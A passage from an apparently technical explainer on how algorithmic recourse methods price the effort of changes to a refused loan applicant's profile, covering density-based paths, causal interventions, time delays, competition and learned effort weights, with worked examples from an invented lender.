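The new job combines higher pay with less time in the job, which is unusual among these customers, so the correlation raises its distance by almost half. The nearest approved profile has about $1,490 more income and a little over four more months in the job. Without the correlation, it would have $1,000 more income and just under five more months.

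The Mahalanobis distance can assign a lower cost to a change that takes more effort. Getting the raise and waiting six months costs 0.50, while the raise alone costs 0.63. This breaks the rule of Ustun and colleagues that a larger change should never cost less. The distance is also symmetric, as l_p distances are.

The other part of the cost uses the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. In the simplest version, with one neighbour, it divides the distance from the new profile to the nearest real customer by the distance from that customer to the next one. (The result is never allowed to fall below 1.) If the new profile is 0.3 from the nearest customer, and that customer is 0.1 from the next, the factor is 3. A value near 1 means that the profile is ordinary. The whole cost is then, in outline,

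cost = Mahalanobis distance + λ × local outlier factor

The choice of λ can change the advice, and the applicant's circumstances don't determine which value is right. Suppose few customers earn $30,000 after 18 months in a job, so the factor for waiting is 5, while the factor for the raise is 1. With λ = 0.05, waiting has the lower cost, at 0.56 against 0.68 for the raise. With λ = 0.1, the raise has the lower cost, at 0.73 against 0.81 for waiting.

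Kanamori and colleagues find the lowest-cost action by mixed-integer linear optimisation, a method related to the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, and report that it compared well with existing methods on real data sets. But correlations, like MADs, describe differences between people. Pay and tenure may be correlated at this lender because civil servants earn more than its other customers and have longer tenure. If so, the correlation is irrelevant to a warehouse worker who asks for a raise.

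### A route through other customers

A low-skilled mortgage applicant may find it hard to double their salary without first gaining skills. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, use this example to argue that advice should come with a feasible path to the new profile. They look for a path that runs through well-populated regions of the data, where others have similar profiles. In its general form, the cost of a path γ is

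∫ f(p(γ(t))) × |γ′(t)| dt

where p is the density of people at each point and f is a rate that rises as the density falls. A step through a crowded region is cheap, and a step of the same length through an empty one is expensive. The program approximates this cost with a graph:

1. Each person in the training data becomes a node. An edge joins two people if the distance between them is at most a limit ε and a "conditions function" permits the move. This function can rule out getting younger, for example.
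2. The program gives each edge the weight f(density at the midpoint) × distance. In the experiments, f is the negative logarithm.
3. It marks as targets the people whom the model approves with enough confidence and who are in a dense enough region.
4. Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the cheapest route found so far, finds the cheapest path from the applicant to a target.

(A programmer should follow the paper's text for step 1. The printed pseudocode leaves out an edge only if the pair is too far apart and the move is permitted, so it joins every pair whose move is forbidden.)

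Suppose the invented lender has four customers who, like the applicant, each have no degree and one past default. Distances are l_1, where $10,000 of income or two years in the job counts as 1, and ε is 0.35.

- Customer 1 earns $30,000, has been in the job for 1.5 years and scores 8.
- Customer 2 earns $32,000, has 1.1 years and scores 7.6.
- Customer 3 earns $34,000, has 1.2 years and scores 8.2.
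- Customer 4 earns $35,000, has 1 year and scores 8.

The densities below are relative to the most crowded point in the data.

| Step | Distance | Density | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant to customer 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Applicant to customer 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Customer 2 to customer 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

The route to customer 3 costs 0.15, while the route to customer 1 is half as long but costs 0.58. The program therefore recommends $4,000 more income and ten more weeks in the job. Customer 4's profile is exactly what the applicant's would be after a $5,000 raise, but no route leads there. The direct step is too long, and the steps from customers 2 and 3 would shorten the applicant's time in the job by a few weeks, which is impossible.

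The result depends on how the program measures density. A density is a number of people per unit of income and job time, so recording income in dollars instead of thousands makes every density a thousand times smaller. If the program used these raw densities but kept the same distances, the route to customer 1 would cost 2.30 and the route to customer 3 would cost 3.60, so the advice would be to wait. Poyiadzi and colleagues require a density between 0 and 1 but leave the choice of scale to the programmer. They also describe two variants that need no density estimate, because a long gap between neighbours indicates a thinly populated region.

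Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial data set and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of intermediate images. On the artificial data, strict settings produced no counterfactual, looser settings produced a good one, and still looser settings produced a bad one. They left it to future work to check on real data whether the suggested paths match the changes people make.

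That check matters because each edge joins two different people. Customer 2 may never have been in the applicant's position, and may have started the job on $32,000. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, describes its central idea as a hypothesis that a change is actionable if a path of training examples leads to it. Records that follow the same customers over several years would test this hypothesis better than any number of snapshots.

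FACE is also difficult to run on large datasets. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used an implementation whose memory use grows with the square of the number of people, so 100,000 customers mean 10 billion pairs. The researchers therefore ran it on a sample, which may leave out the people who connect one region to another. They also kept only the end point of each path and applied the changes in random order, which discards the path that set FACE apart.

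### Common routes that are closed to some people

An applicant may be unable to take a route that many others have taken. The survey by Karimi and colleagues gives the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Many students with similar records but other birthplaces get visas, so a profile with the same record and a different birthplace is plausible, but the student can't change where they were born.

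FACE can handle this case if birthplace is in the file, because the conditions function can remove the edges between people born in different places. A person can also have edges removed for personal reasons, such as being unwilling to get divorced, an example Poyiadzi and colleagues give. But if the file doesn't record whether the applicant's contract is about to end, or whether they care for a parent, the program can't remove edges on those grounds.

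Past exclusion can also affect the cost through the data. Suppose the lender used to turn away most women, and only 50 of its 2,000 approved customers are women. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest removing edges between people of different sex, since an applicant can't change sex. A woman then has 50 possible targets, compared with 1,950 for a man. Her nearest target is likely to be farther away, and the program may find no path to it, even if today's model would treat her like a man with the same income and job time. The penalty in DACE raises her cost in a similar way if sex is one of the features.

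If the programmer keeps the edges between men and women, a woman gets routes that reflect men's careers. Neither keeping nor removing these edges shows which changes are easy for her, because few women had the chance to make those changes as approved customers.

### The cheapest set of interventions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, start from actions and their effects. They describe the applicant's world with a structural causal model, which consists of the observed features, unobserved background variables, and an equation for each feature that determines its value from its direct causes and its background variable. A graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect shows the same structure. Budde and colleagues suggest thinking of the background variables as whatever the known causes don't explain.

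In the main example, a person earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank and has been refused a loan. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000, and this person has only $200,000. People in this world save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

To predict the effect of a raise to $85,000, the method takes three steps:

1. It works out the background variable from the person's data. Since 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, U is $2,500.
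2. It sets the salary to $85,000. Setting a feature directly is an intervention, written do(salary := 85,000).
3. It recalculates everything downstream. Savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The lender's total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, and the person gets the loan. A method that ignored the link would set a target of $100,000 in salary or $30,000 in savings.

With this machinery, recourse becomes the following problem, in which A is a set of interventions and x′ is the profile after A and all its knock-on effects:

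minimise cost(A), such that the model's decision on x′ is favourable, the person can carry out A, and x′ is plausible

In the experiments, the cost is

cost(A) = sum of |d_i| / R_i over the features the person acts on

where R_i is the range of feature i. The raise costs $10,000 divided by the range of salaries. The extra $3,000 of savings costs nothing, because the person does nothing more to get it.

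Ordinary counterfactual explanations can also hide a cost. The profile with a salary of $100,000 and savings of $25,000 assumes that savings stay the same after the raise. To match it exactly, the person would have to stop saving 30% of the extra pay, which might take some effort and would be bad advice. Karimi and colleagues prove that, apart from rare special cases, making the changes an explanation describes produces exactly the described profile only if none of the changed features affects another.

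An intervention leaves some links between features intact. Someone who borrows money from family to increase their savings will normally keep saving from their salary, so the loan should add to the 30% they save, not replace it. Karimi and colleagues handle this with additive interventions. They also distinguish features that a person can set, such as a bank balance, from features that change only when something else does, such as a credit score.

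### The new job as an intervention

A causal model accounts for the effects of taking a new job only if it represents the job. Karimi and colleagues note, following Barocas and colleagues, that finding a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment, but they leave such actions to later work. If the model for the invented applicant contains only the lender's four features, with no arrow between income and job time, do(income := 35) gives a score of 8. If the applicant reaches that income by changing employers, the score is 6 because job time changes too.

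The remedy is to add a variable for changing jobs, with arrows to both income and job time, even though the lender's file has no such entry. The program would then predict the 6 and reject the advice for any job paying less than $45,000. But it would also need a cost for changing jobs. Under the cost above, a yes/no variable has a range of 1, so switching employers would cost as much as going from the lowest income in the data to the highest, even for an applicant who already has an offer and only has to sign it.

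Staying in the job shows more clearly what the causal cost changes. Suppose the employer has a seniority scale that adds $2,400 a year to pay, spread evenly over the year. After five months the applicant earns $1,000 more and scores 6.2 + 2.83 − 1 = 8.03. With the scales used in the FACE example, the l_1 distance of this change is 0.21 for the wait plus 0.10 for the raise. The total of 0.31 is more than the 0.25 for waiting six months at the same pay. The causal cost includes only the wait, because the raise follows from it without the applicant having to ask, so the five-month plan costs 0.21 and is better.

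The causal cost still ignores delays between cause and effect. Because it adds nothing for knock-on effects, it favours changing root causes, which may act slowly.

### A causal model with an l_p price

Karimi and colleagues compared their method, which searches for the cheapest interventions, with ordinary counterfactuals for 50 people whom a model had rejected. They used data on German borrowers and causal equations fitted by linear regression. The actions from ordinary counterfactuals cost on average 39% more under a logistic regression and 65% more under a decision tree. The search for the cheapest interventions could not have done worse by its own measure of cost, because it can always choose the same actions as the ordinary method.

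The effort saved by the causal method depends on how changes in different features are scaled. One 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938. The ordinary method's recommendation was to wait six years. The causal method's was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the loan by two months. Karimi and colleagues report that this took 42% less effort. Their figures imply that a year of waiting counted as much as borrowing about $320 less. If it had counted as much as borrowing less than $160 less, the six-year wait would have taken less effort than the causal recommendation. The man would probably reject that ranking, though he might also object to getting only 59% of the money he asked for.

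The salary example implies a similar exchange rate. Karimi and colleagues calculate that saving $5,000 has about twice the cost of getting a $10,000 raise, so a dollar of savings counts as much as four dollars of salary. But someone earning $75,000 may well find it easier to save $5,000 once than to get a permanent $10,000 raise.

The causal model improves the prediction of what an action will do, but an l_p norm still measures how hard the action is, so the faults of scaled distance remain. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues list l_1, l_2 and combinations of norms as the usual costs for actions, with the percentile shift as the main exception.

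### When nobody knows the causal graph

Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know the true causal model. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) consider the requirement for a complete model too strict for most practical uses, but they also show what can go wrong without a causal model. In their example, a lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If spending stays the same, the applicant needs 0.5 more income. If people spend a share α of each extra unit they earn, the applicant needs 0.5 / (1 − α) more. An applicant who spends half of any raise therefore needs 1 unit more, and one who spends all of it can never qualify by earning more.

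Plečko and colleagues add that even a correct model may not predict the outcome of a second attempt, because the background variables can change too. A student who fails an exam and then attends office hours retakes it with the same ability but perhaps with less sleep or more stress. Karimi and colleagues' method keeps the background variables fixed. Plečko and colleagues let them change in part and show how to learn the effects from records of the same people before and after they acted.

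A data set usually can't show which graph is right, either. Pay and job time may be correlated because of the seniority scale, or because well-paid people have less reason to leave. If the second explanation is true, the applicant gets no automatic raise, scores 7.83 after five months and is refused again. Waiting six months works in both cases, so one extra month protects the applicant against the wrong graph.

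In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) list the causal graphs that fit the data equally well, estimate the equations for each, and look for the lowest-cost action that succeeds under all of them. In their mortgage example, the data can't show whether an applicant's savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The lowest-cost action under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both at a slightly higher cost.

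Sometimes no action works under the required share of the graphs. Li and colleagues built a deliberately difficult test in which 20 graphs fitted the data. All 100 people had an action that worked under at least 60% of the graphs, but 95 had one that worked under at least 80%, and only 38 had one that worked under at least 90%.

Relaxing the requirement gives more people advice, but some of it is wrong. In a larger simulation with 1,000 people, the relaxed method offered advice to 436 people instead of 341, but the advice worked for only 184 people instead of 251. At least 67 people therefore lost working advice that the strict rule would have given them, presumably because the relaxed search found them a lower-cost action that failed under the true graph. Someone who spends a year following advice would probably prefer the strict rule. These simulations measure cost with l_2 distance, and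 others in the paper use a weighted l_1 distance.

### When the lender retrains on people who followed its advice

Borrowers can game a lender's model, for example by opening dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) points out that causal recourse may recommend such changes because it is designed to change the prediction. A variant, improvement-focused recourse, recommends only changes to the causes of the outcome the lender wants to predict, such as repayment.

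Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when everyone follows the advice and the lender then trains a new model on the results. Their lender uses a linear score with weights w. A matrix G adds up each feature's effects on itself and the others, both direct and through intermediate features. With the seniority scale, for instance, an extra year in the job adds 2 points directly and 0.48 through higher pay, so its total effect is 2.48. Each person takes the action a that maximises

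gain in score − (1/κ) × aᵀCa

where C is a matrix of costs and κ says how strongly people respond to the lender's advice. As in the method of Karimi and colleagues, the cost covers only the action and not its knock-on effects. The best action has an exact formula:

a = (κ/2) × C⁻¹Gw

If each feature has a separate cost, people act on a feature in proportion to its total effect on the score divided by its cost. The formula doesn't contain the person's own data, so everyone receives the same advice, including people who already score well. This is because the score is assumed to be linear with no threshold, and the cost is assumed to be the same wherever a person starts.

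Avasarala and colleagues prove that the lender's problem can still be hard. If a lender wants the model that is most accurate after people have responded, the error curve may have several low points. In their one-person example, the error for a weight w is (w² − w − 1)². It is zero at about 1.62 and −0.62 and higher in between, so a search that only moves downhill can end at either.

They therefore look for a stable model, one that the lender would get again by retraining on the data its own advice produced. They prove that repeated retraining gets close to such a model, with high probability, if κ is small enough. κ must be smaller when features affect each other strongly and when actions take little effort, because people's data then change more each time the model changes. Under the same conditions, the stable model is also close to the most accurate one, and the gap between them grows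 in proportion to κ.

For the two data sets in the experiments, the guarantee holds only for κ up to about 0.00000001, while the experiments used values as high as 15. On simulated loan data with seven features, full retraining settled quickly for small κ but not for 5, 10 or 15. On the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every value tested. A slower method that adjusts the model a little each time made steady progress on both data sets.

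Avasarala and colleagues then compared the stable model with one that ignored people's responses. The second model did worse, and the gap widened as κ grew. This is good evidence that lenders should anticipate how people will react, but weaker evidence for causal recourse in particular, because Avasarala and colleagues didn't compare it with advice that leaves out the links between features. They also treated the causal graph as known and estimated the strength of each link by regression.

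The Taiwan experiment also can't show whether anyone would repay more reliably, because the outcome people are supposed to improve is itself the output of a logistic regression. According to the paper, this output is the probability that a customer's label is 1, which marks a default in the original data. The method treats higher scores as better, so unless the code reverses the labels, the simulated customers are raising their predicted probability of default.

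The experiments show that an action can change features it does not directly act on. When Avasarala and colleagues made it impossible to act on savings directly, savings still changed substantially because people acted on features that affect savings. The same happened to the credit limit in the Taiwan data.

Avasarala and colleagues chose the costs by hand. They tried four sets, varied each at random 20 times and found broadly the same results. In the main set for the loan data, the cost is 3 for education, 1.5 for income and 1 for savings, so a change in education counts as twice as hard as a change of the same size in income. In the main set for the Taiwan data, changing the credit limit has a tenth of the cost of changing the payment history, although the bank sets the limit.

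## Time as a cost

Causal cost favours interventions on root causes and ignores delays, so the advice that minimises it can take years to work. *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Beretta and Cinquini, 2023) gives the example of a person who wants a higher salary, in a model where college raises skill and skill raises salary. The person could go to college or raise their skill directly with a training course, which would probably be the better choice. But the model's equations don't include time, so the years of study add nothing to the causal cost. If college has a strong enough effect on skill, it therefore has a lower causal cost than the course for the same gain in salary.

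Beretta and Cinquini make time a second part of the cost:

cost = size of the change + λ × time until its effect arrives

In their example, the size is an l_2 distance and λ is the weight on each unit of time. They give every arrow in the causal graph a response time, which is the delay between a change in the cause and the change in its effect. The time along a path is the sum of the response times on its arrows.

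### When the effect arrives

An action can affect the score through several paths. The simpler version of the time term uses the longest path, because the full effect arrives only when the slowest process has finished. If a person changes several features at once, the slowest change determines the time.

Beretta and Cinquini point out that in this version one slow arrow can dominate the cost even if it carries almost none of the effect. They instead average the path times, weighting each path by its effect on the outcome. In a linear model, a path's effect is the product of the coefficients on its arrows.

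Suppose the invented applicant could finish a degree in three years, which adds 1 point, and a year later get a job that pays $10,000 more, which adds 2 points. The longest path takes 48 months, and the average time, weighted by points, is (1 × 36 + 2 × 48) / 3 = 44 months. If the degree also added 0.01 points after 20 years, the longest path would rise to 240 months, but the average would rise only to about 45.

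However, the applicant is only one point short, and the degree adds that point after 36 months. Both versions measure how long the whole effect takes, but a refused person needs only enough of it to reach the threshold.

The average has another problem when some effects are harmful. Suppose a change lowers the score by 1.5 points after two months and raises it by 2 points after 12. The 2023 paper weights paths by their signed effects, which gives (2 × 12 − 1.5 × 2) / 0.5 = 42 months, far longer than either path takes. Beretta uses absolute values in the later thesis, which gives 7.7 months. By then only the harmful effect has occurred, so the person scores lower than at the start.

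Both versions also give each arrow one fixed time, whatever the size of the change, so six more months in a job would take as long as six more years. Beretta and Cinquini do allow the times to differ between people. For example, getting fit through diet and exercise takes longer for some than others, depending on age, sex and weight.

### The price of a month

At lender 2, the scaled distance is 0.33 for the $5,000 raise and 0.5 for six more months in the job, so the lender recommends the raise. Suppose the applicant's employer reviews pay once a year, and the raise would take 12 months to arrive. The costs then depend on λ, the price of a month:

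| Price of a month | Raise, 12 months | Waiting, 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.028 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Lender 2's advice changes from the raise to waiting when the weight on a month's delay exceeds about 0.028. At that weight, a month's delay counts as much as earning about $417 more a year, because lender 2 counts $15,000 of income as a distance of 1. Lender 1 recommends waiting at any weight, so the two lenders agree above that threshold. A month is the same length for both lenders, but their MADs differ.

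The 12-month raise is not sensible for this applicant at any price of time, though, since the applicant would qualify after six months in the job anyway. The formula does not account for this because it assumes the rest of the profile stays fixed while the action takes effect. Time in the job grows without any action, so after three months the applicant would need a raise of only $2,500.

The advice also depends on the assumed times. If the raise took one month instead of 12, lender 2 would recommend it whatever the cost per month, and lender 1 would recommend it if that cost were more than 0.05.

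The time term separates the degree from the past default, which l_p distance treats as equally far away. A three-year degree costs 1 + 36λ, or about 2 when λ, the cost per month, is 0.028. The lender counts any past default, however old, so no amount of waiting removes it. Its cost is therefore infinite, and the program needs no separate rule to exclude it. If the lender counted only the last five years, a default from four years ago would drop out after 12 months without any work by the applicant. The formula would still include a distance of 1 for it, in addition to the cost of the 12 months.

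### A deadline instead of a price

Beretta and Cinquini also suggest using time as a constraint. For example, someone may need to buy a house and move in within two months of applying for a loan. The program then looks for the lowest-cost action that takes effect before the deadline. Beretta describes this as pruning the causal graph, since a shorter deadline leaves fewer features worth acting on.

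A deadline is easier for an applicant to state than a penalty on time, because it doesn't depend on the lender's scale. With a deadline of five months, the program would reject both the six-month wait and the 12-month raise, and the applicant would learn that neither will work in time. But a deadline doesn't favor the faster of two changes that both meet it. With a deadline of a year, lender 2 would again recommend the 12-month raise over the six-month wait, because the raise has the smaller distance. The program would need both a deadline and a penalty on time to avoid this.

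### Sending people back to college

Beretta and Cinquini tested whether causal recourse favours root causes in a simulation based on the German Credit data. The simulation uses linear equations for gender, age, education, job, loan amount, loan duration, income and savings, and they drew 10,000 people from it. They then raised each feature by an amount that had the same cost and measured how much the average outcome improved per unit of cost.

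| Feature | Improvement per unit of cost |
|---|---|
| Education | 0.181 |
| Income | 0.137 |
| Job | 0.087 |
| Savings | 0.066 |

A program that ignores time would therefore advise people to study before advising them to earn more. Beretta and Cinquini's experiment illustrates this problem but doesn't test their solution, because they didn't run it using their own cost with the time term.

The result also depends on equations they wrote themselves. They first tried the model from an earlier paper on causal recourse, where education had an effect of 0.000 and income had an effect of 0.058. They judged that model unrealistic because its random noise drowned out the effects of any reasonable action. In their replacement, one unit of education adds 24 units of income, 4 directly and 20 through a better job. The experiment shows that the bias can occur, but not how common it is.

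The published equations also don't explain the whole table. If the printed noise figures are standard deviations, a unit of cost spent on the job raises income by 10, while a unit spent directly on income raises it by 4. Job should then come out ahead of income, but the table puts income ahead of job. The conflict remains if the figures are variances. Education is well ahead of income under either reading.

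### Why a raise can look too cheap

The usual way to scale a change is to divide it by the feature's standard deviation across the population. Beretta and Cinquini object that features late in the causal order inherit variation from their causes. In their simulated world, incomes differ mostly because people's ages differ, and age affects education, job and income. Dividing by the large total spread of incomes makes any given raise look small. In their experiment, they divide instead by what they call the proper spread, the variation that remains once the causes are fixed.

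The published equations show how much this matters. The table gives the rise in income from one unit of cost:

| Changes divided by | Spent on education | Spent on income |
|---|---|---|
| Total spread | 267 | 389 |
| Proper spread | 24 | 4 |

A program that ignores time would recommend the raise if it scaled changes by the total spread, but study if it used the proper spread. The experiment's bias toward education therefore appears only after the scaling is corrected. A program with the usual scaling might recommend the quicker option, but only because its scaling error happens to offset its failure to account for time.

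The proper spread is probably a better guide to what one person can change, since it compares people whose circumstances are otherwise alike. But, like MAD, it still measures differences between people. (The thesis prints the variance as the divisor in the usual cost, which would make the result depend on units. The 2023 paper correctly prints the standard deviation.)

### What else a cost has to allow for

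Beretta's thesis treats the choice of cost as the central difficulty in recourse. Researchers usually start from a distance and add penalties, such as those for unrealistic profiles or changing too many features. An infinite penalty rules out a change. Beretta argues that such penalties cannot easily fix the faults of the underlying distance.

One fault is that the cost stays fixed once the system is in use. Suppose a lender's program treats earning a degree as easier than changing jobs, so it keeps recommending study. If customers consistently change jobs instead, that is evidence that the cost is wrong, but a fixed cost can't be updated to reflect this. Beretta suggests using people's responses to learn an average cost that each person could then adjust.

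An analogy in the thesis compares recourse to finding a mountain refuge for the night. The nearest refuge in a straight line may lie across a ravine, so a climber with a map would choose the one they can reach soonest. The analogy counts only time as a cost, which is reasonable for a climber when night is close. An applicant may also care about money or effort, and then needs a way to weigh them against time.

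People also differ in how they value time. Beretta suggests that older borrowers may value a month more because they have fewer working years left to recover from a setback. This is plausible on average, but a lender that used age to estimate the value of a month would be guessing about each person. A young applicant who has to pay a deposit on Friday may value time far more than a retired one.

Ignoring time can also hide unequal treatment. Two groups may be advised to make changes of the same size, but one may need much longer to make them, so an audit that compares only distances would find no gap. Beretta proposes calling recommendations fair only if they stay fair under any deadline. This is a demanding test, because two groups might have equal access to loans within two years but very unequal access within six months. In the thesis, Beretta illustrates these cases with invented examples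 and doesn't measure them in real populations.

### Advice that expires while someone follows it

A person's circumstances can also change during a delay. Suppose the applicant's employer keeps cutting overtime, and annual income falls by $1,000 each month. After six months, the applicant has gained 1 point for time in the job but lost 1.2 for income, and scores 6.8. The advice to wait was correct when the lender gave it, but the applicant is now further from a loan than at the start. A $5,000 raise in the sixth month would bring the score only to 7.8.

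In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), De Toni, Teso and colleagues study this problem with a causal model in which features change from one time step to the next. They keep the lender's rule fixed, so only the people change. They treat each action, such as getting a degree, as a single change that takes effect when the person completes it.

"Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse" proves that the best advice for a particular person's future can't be determined unless that future is fully deterministic. Individual causal recourse infers a person's background variables from their present data, but those data don't reveal future shocks. Advice based on what works for similar people is easier to keep valid. It stays optimal over time if the population's statistics stay constant, but trends such as inflation break this condition.

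Asking for new advice later doesn't solve the problem, because the new advice also takes time to carry out. A lender could help by adding a safety margin, such as recommending a $7,000 raise instead of $5,000, but De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually exceed it.

Their own method uses a forecast in place of a fixed margin:

1. It draws many possible versions of the person at the time when the action will be complete.
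2. It finds the version for which the current advice works worst.
3. It adjusts the advice to help that version, with a penalty on the size of the change.
4. It repeats this until the advice works for every version or stops improving.

They tested the method on simulated people based on three real data sets, with trends and seasonal swings that they added themselves. The forecasting model learned from the first 50 time steps. On the loan data, the share of advice that worked was:

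| Time step | With forecast | Best method without forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 70 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

Income was the feature with the trend, but only the method with a forecast included it in its advice.

The average of 0.72 at step 100 has a standard deviation of 0.41 over ten runs, which is close to the largest spread possible for shares with that average. The advice therefore probably worked for nearly everyone in most runs and for hardly anyone in the others, and an applicant would not know which kind of run they were in.

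The forecast was less useful on the other data sets. On census data, 96% of the advice based on it still worked at step 100, against 97% for the best method without a forecast. On reoffending data, the gap was wider, at 78% against 87%, because the forecasting model underestimated the trend. With a perfect forecast, the method beat all the others there too. The researchers chose the trends, so the experiments can't show how quickly real advice expires.

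De Toni and colleagues measure the burden on the person with ordinary l_1 distance. Their method accounts for how time affects whether the advice will work, but it assigns no cost to delay. Beretta and Cinquini include delay in the cost but assume that the advice will still work when the person has finished following it. An applicant needs a method that includes the cost of delay and accounts for whether the advice will still work.

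### When other applicants follow the same advice

Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. Suppose the invented lender, which approves everyone who scores 8 or more, has money for only 40 loans, and exactly 40 of its 100 applicants score at least 8. It advises the other 60 on how to reach 8, and 20 of them do. If everyone applies again, the original 40 still qualify, so 60 people compete for 40 loans, and the 20 can at best tie with the weakest of the original 40.

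*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) tests advice to refused applicants when the acceptance threshold moves, using four real data sets and two artificial ones. In the default setup, the lender accepts the top 40%, lets the refused applicants act on its advice, and then sets a new threshold that again accepts 40%. Advice to reach the old threshold did hardly better than no advice, although people incurred a cost by following it.

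The alternative is to advise only some people and have them aim above the old threshold. Jabbari's program chooses whom to advise and each person's target score, taking the expected new threshold into account. Cost is l_2 distance on standardised features, and each person's cost is capped at a fixed budget. On census data from 195,665 Californians, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of refused people who were later accepted from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average cost from 0.05 to 1.11.

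A simpler policy that gave everyone the same target achieved about the same acceptance at the larger budget, with an average cost of 0.61. Individual targets therefore had a higher cost for about the same result. The number of refused applicants who can succeed is also limited, because each one who gets in takes someone else's place. With 40 places for 100 people, at most 40 of the 60 refused applicants could be accepted, and only if everyone accepted before lost their place.

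Withholding advice can save people wasted effort. In one artificial data set, advising everyone who could reach their target raised the average cost from 0.148 to 0.223, but acceptance rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. The selection can also be unequal, as on another census data set, where the program advised 83.9% of the eligible men and 66.7% of the eligible women. Jabbari notes that the program's objective doesn't include equality between groups.

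Jabbari's simulation has a single round and no delays. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) simulates repeated rounds, in which people can delay reapplying or give up. The pool starts with 20 candidates, and in each round the lender accepts nine and ten new ones join. The lender's advice should stay valid for T rounds, so that people have time to act on it. Ceccon and colleagues follow Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who argue that recourse should either be permanent or come with an expiry date.

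Their cost multiplies each change by the difficulty of that feature:

cost = |d_1| × difficulty_1 + … + |d_n| × difficulty_n

Difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and affects how likely a person is to succeed at a change, but not how long the change takes. In the easier of the two settings, raising a feature from 0.4 to 0.6 succeeds 97% of the time at a difficulty of 0.10 and 35% of the time at 0.84.

The program starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each difficulty and adjusts it according to which changes people manage to make. For ten features, the errors in its final estimates added up to only about 0.03. This was a favourable test, because the program already had the formula that links difficulty to success. Its advice then had an average cost of 0.059 on this measure, compared with 0.30 for the method of Ustun and colleagues, which looked for the smallest change regardless of difficulty.

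A second part of the program uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to choose the target score for each round. With the usual target, the last threshold, only about 40% of people who followed the advice from Ustun and colleagues' method and reapplied were accepted. The learned targets could raise this to 95%, but then fewer people managed to follow the advice. The share of refused candidates who carried out the advice fully and reapplied fell from 71% when it had to last one round to 45% when it had to last five.

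Part of this fall may come from how Ceccon and colleagues measure it. They assess one round at a time and count people who are still working on the change together with those who failed or gave up. Longer-lasting advice gives people more time to delay, so it scores worse even if they eventually succeed.

A further test drew candidates from the German Credit data:

| | Last threshold as target | Ceccon and colleagues' method |
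|---|---|---|
| Refused candidates who carried out the advice and reapplied | 78% | 40% |
| Of those, accepted | 43% | 89% |
| Both together, approximately | 34% | 36% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. About a third of the refused candidates got in by following the advice under either method, which makes sense because the number of places is fixed. The main difference is that about 44% carried out the advice and still did not get in under one method, compared with about 4% under the other. Neither figure includes people who tried to follow the harder advice and fell short, so the figures may understate the effort wasted under the new method.

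### Where the times come from

None of these researchers measured how long real changes take. Beretta and Cinquini assigned the response times by hand, and Beretta acknowledges in the thesis that they rest on general plausibility, with no rigorous empirical basis. De Toni et al. and Ceccon et al. use time steps that don't correspond to weeks or months, and Jabbari's simulation contains no durations.

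We can know how long some changes take without a study. Adding six months of job tenure takes six months, and universities publish the length of their courses. The time it takes to get a raise or pay down a debt is harder to know and varies more between people.

De Toni and colleagues say that data sets following people over time are unavailable or hard to obtain for this purpose. Banks have records of people who were refused and later applied again, but usually keep them private. De Toni and colleagues suggest extending to other fields an existing EU rule that lets approved researchers use data from large online platforms. Ceccon and colleagues add that records of people who received advice and came back could show how long particular changes take.

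Such records would be incomplete, because people who gave up never reapply. If the slowest people are also the most likely to give up, the estimated times would be too short, and a lender that relied on them would promise results too soon.

Beretta suggests that people could enter the times themselves when they use a recommendation tool. An applicant may not know how much a month counts on the lender's scale, but probably knows the date of their next pay review.

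## Effort weights learned from people's comparisons

Most people could say whether getting a raise or waiting six months would be harder, but they probably couldn't say how many times harder. A program can turn many such comparisons into numbers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### From answers to strengths

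The model gives each item a strength, β. Here the items are changes to a person's file, and a higher strength means an easier change. The probability that someone calls change i easier than change j is

P(i easier than j) = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

Two changes with equal strengths split people evenly. Otherwise the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose the invented lender asks 100 people whether six more months in the same job or $5,000 more income would be easier, and 80 choose the six months. The odds are 4 to 1, so the strengths of the two changes differ by ln 4, about 1.39.

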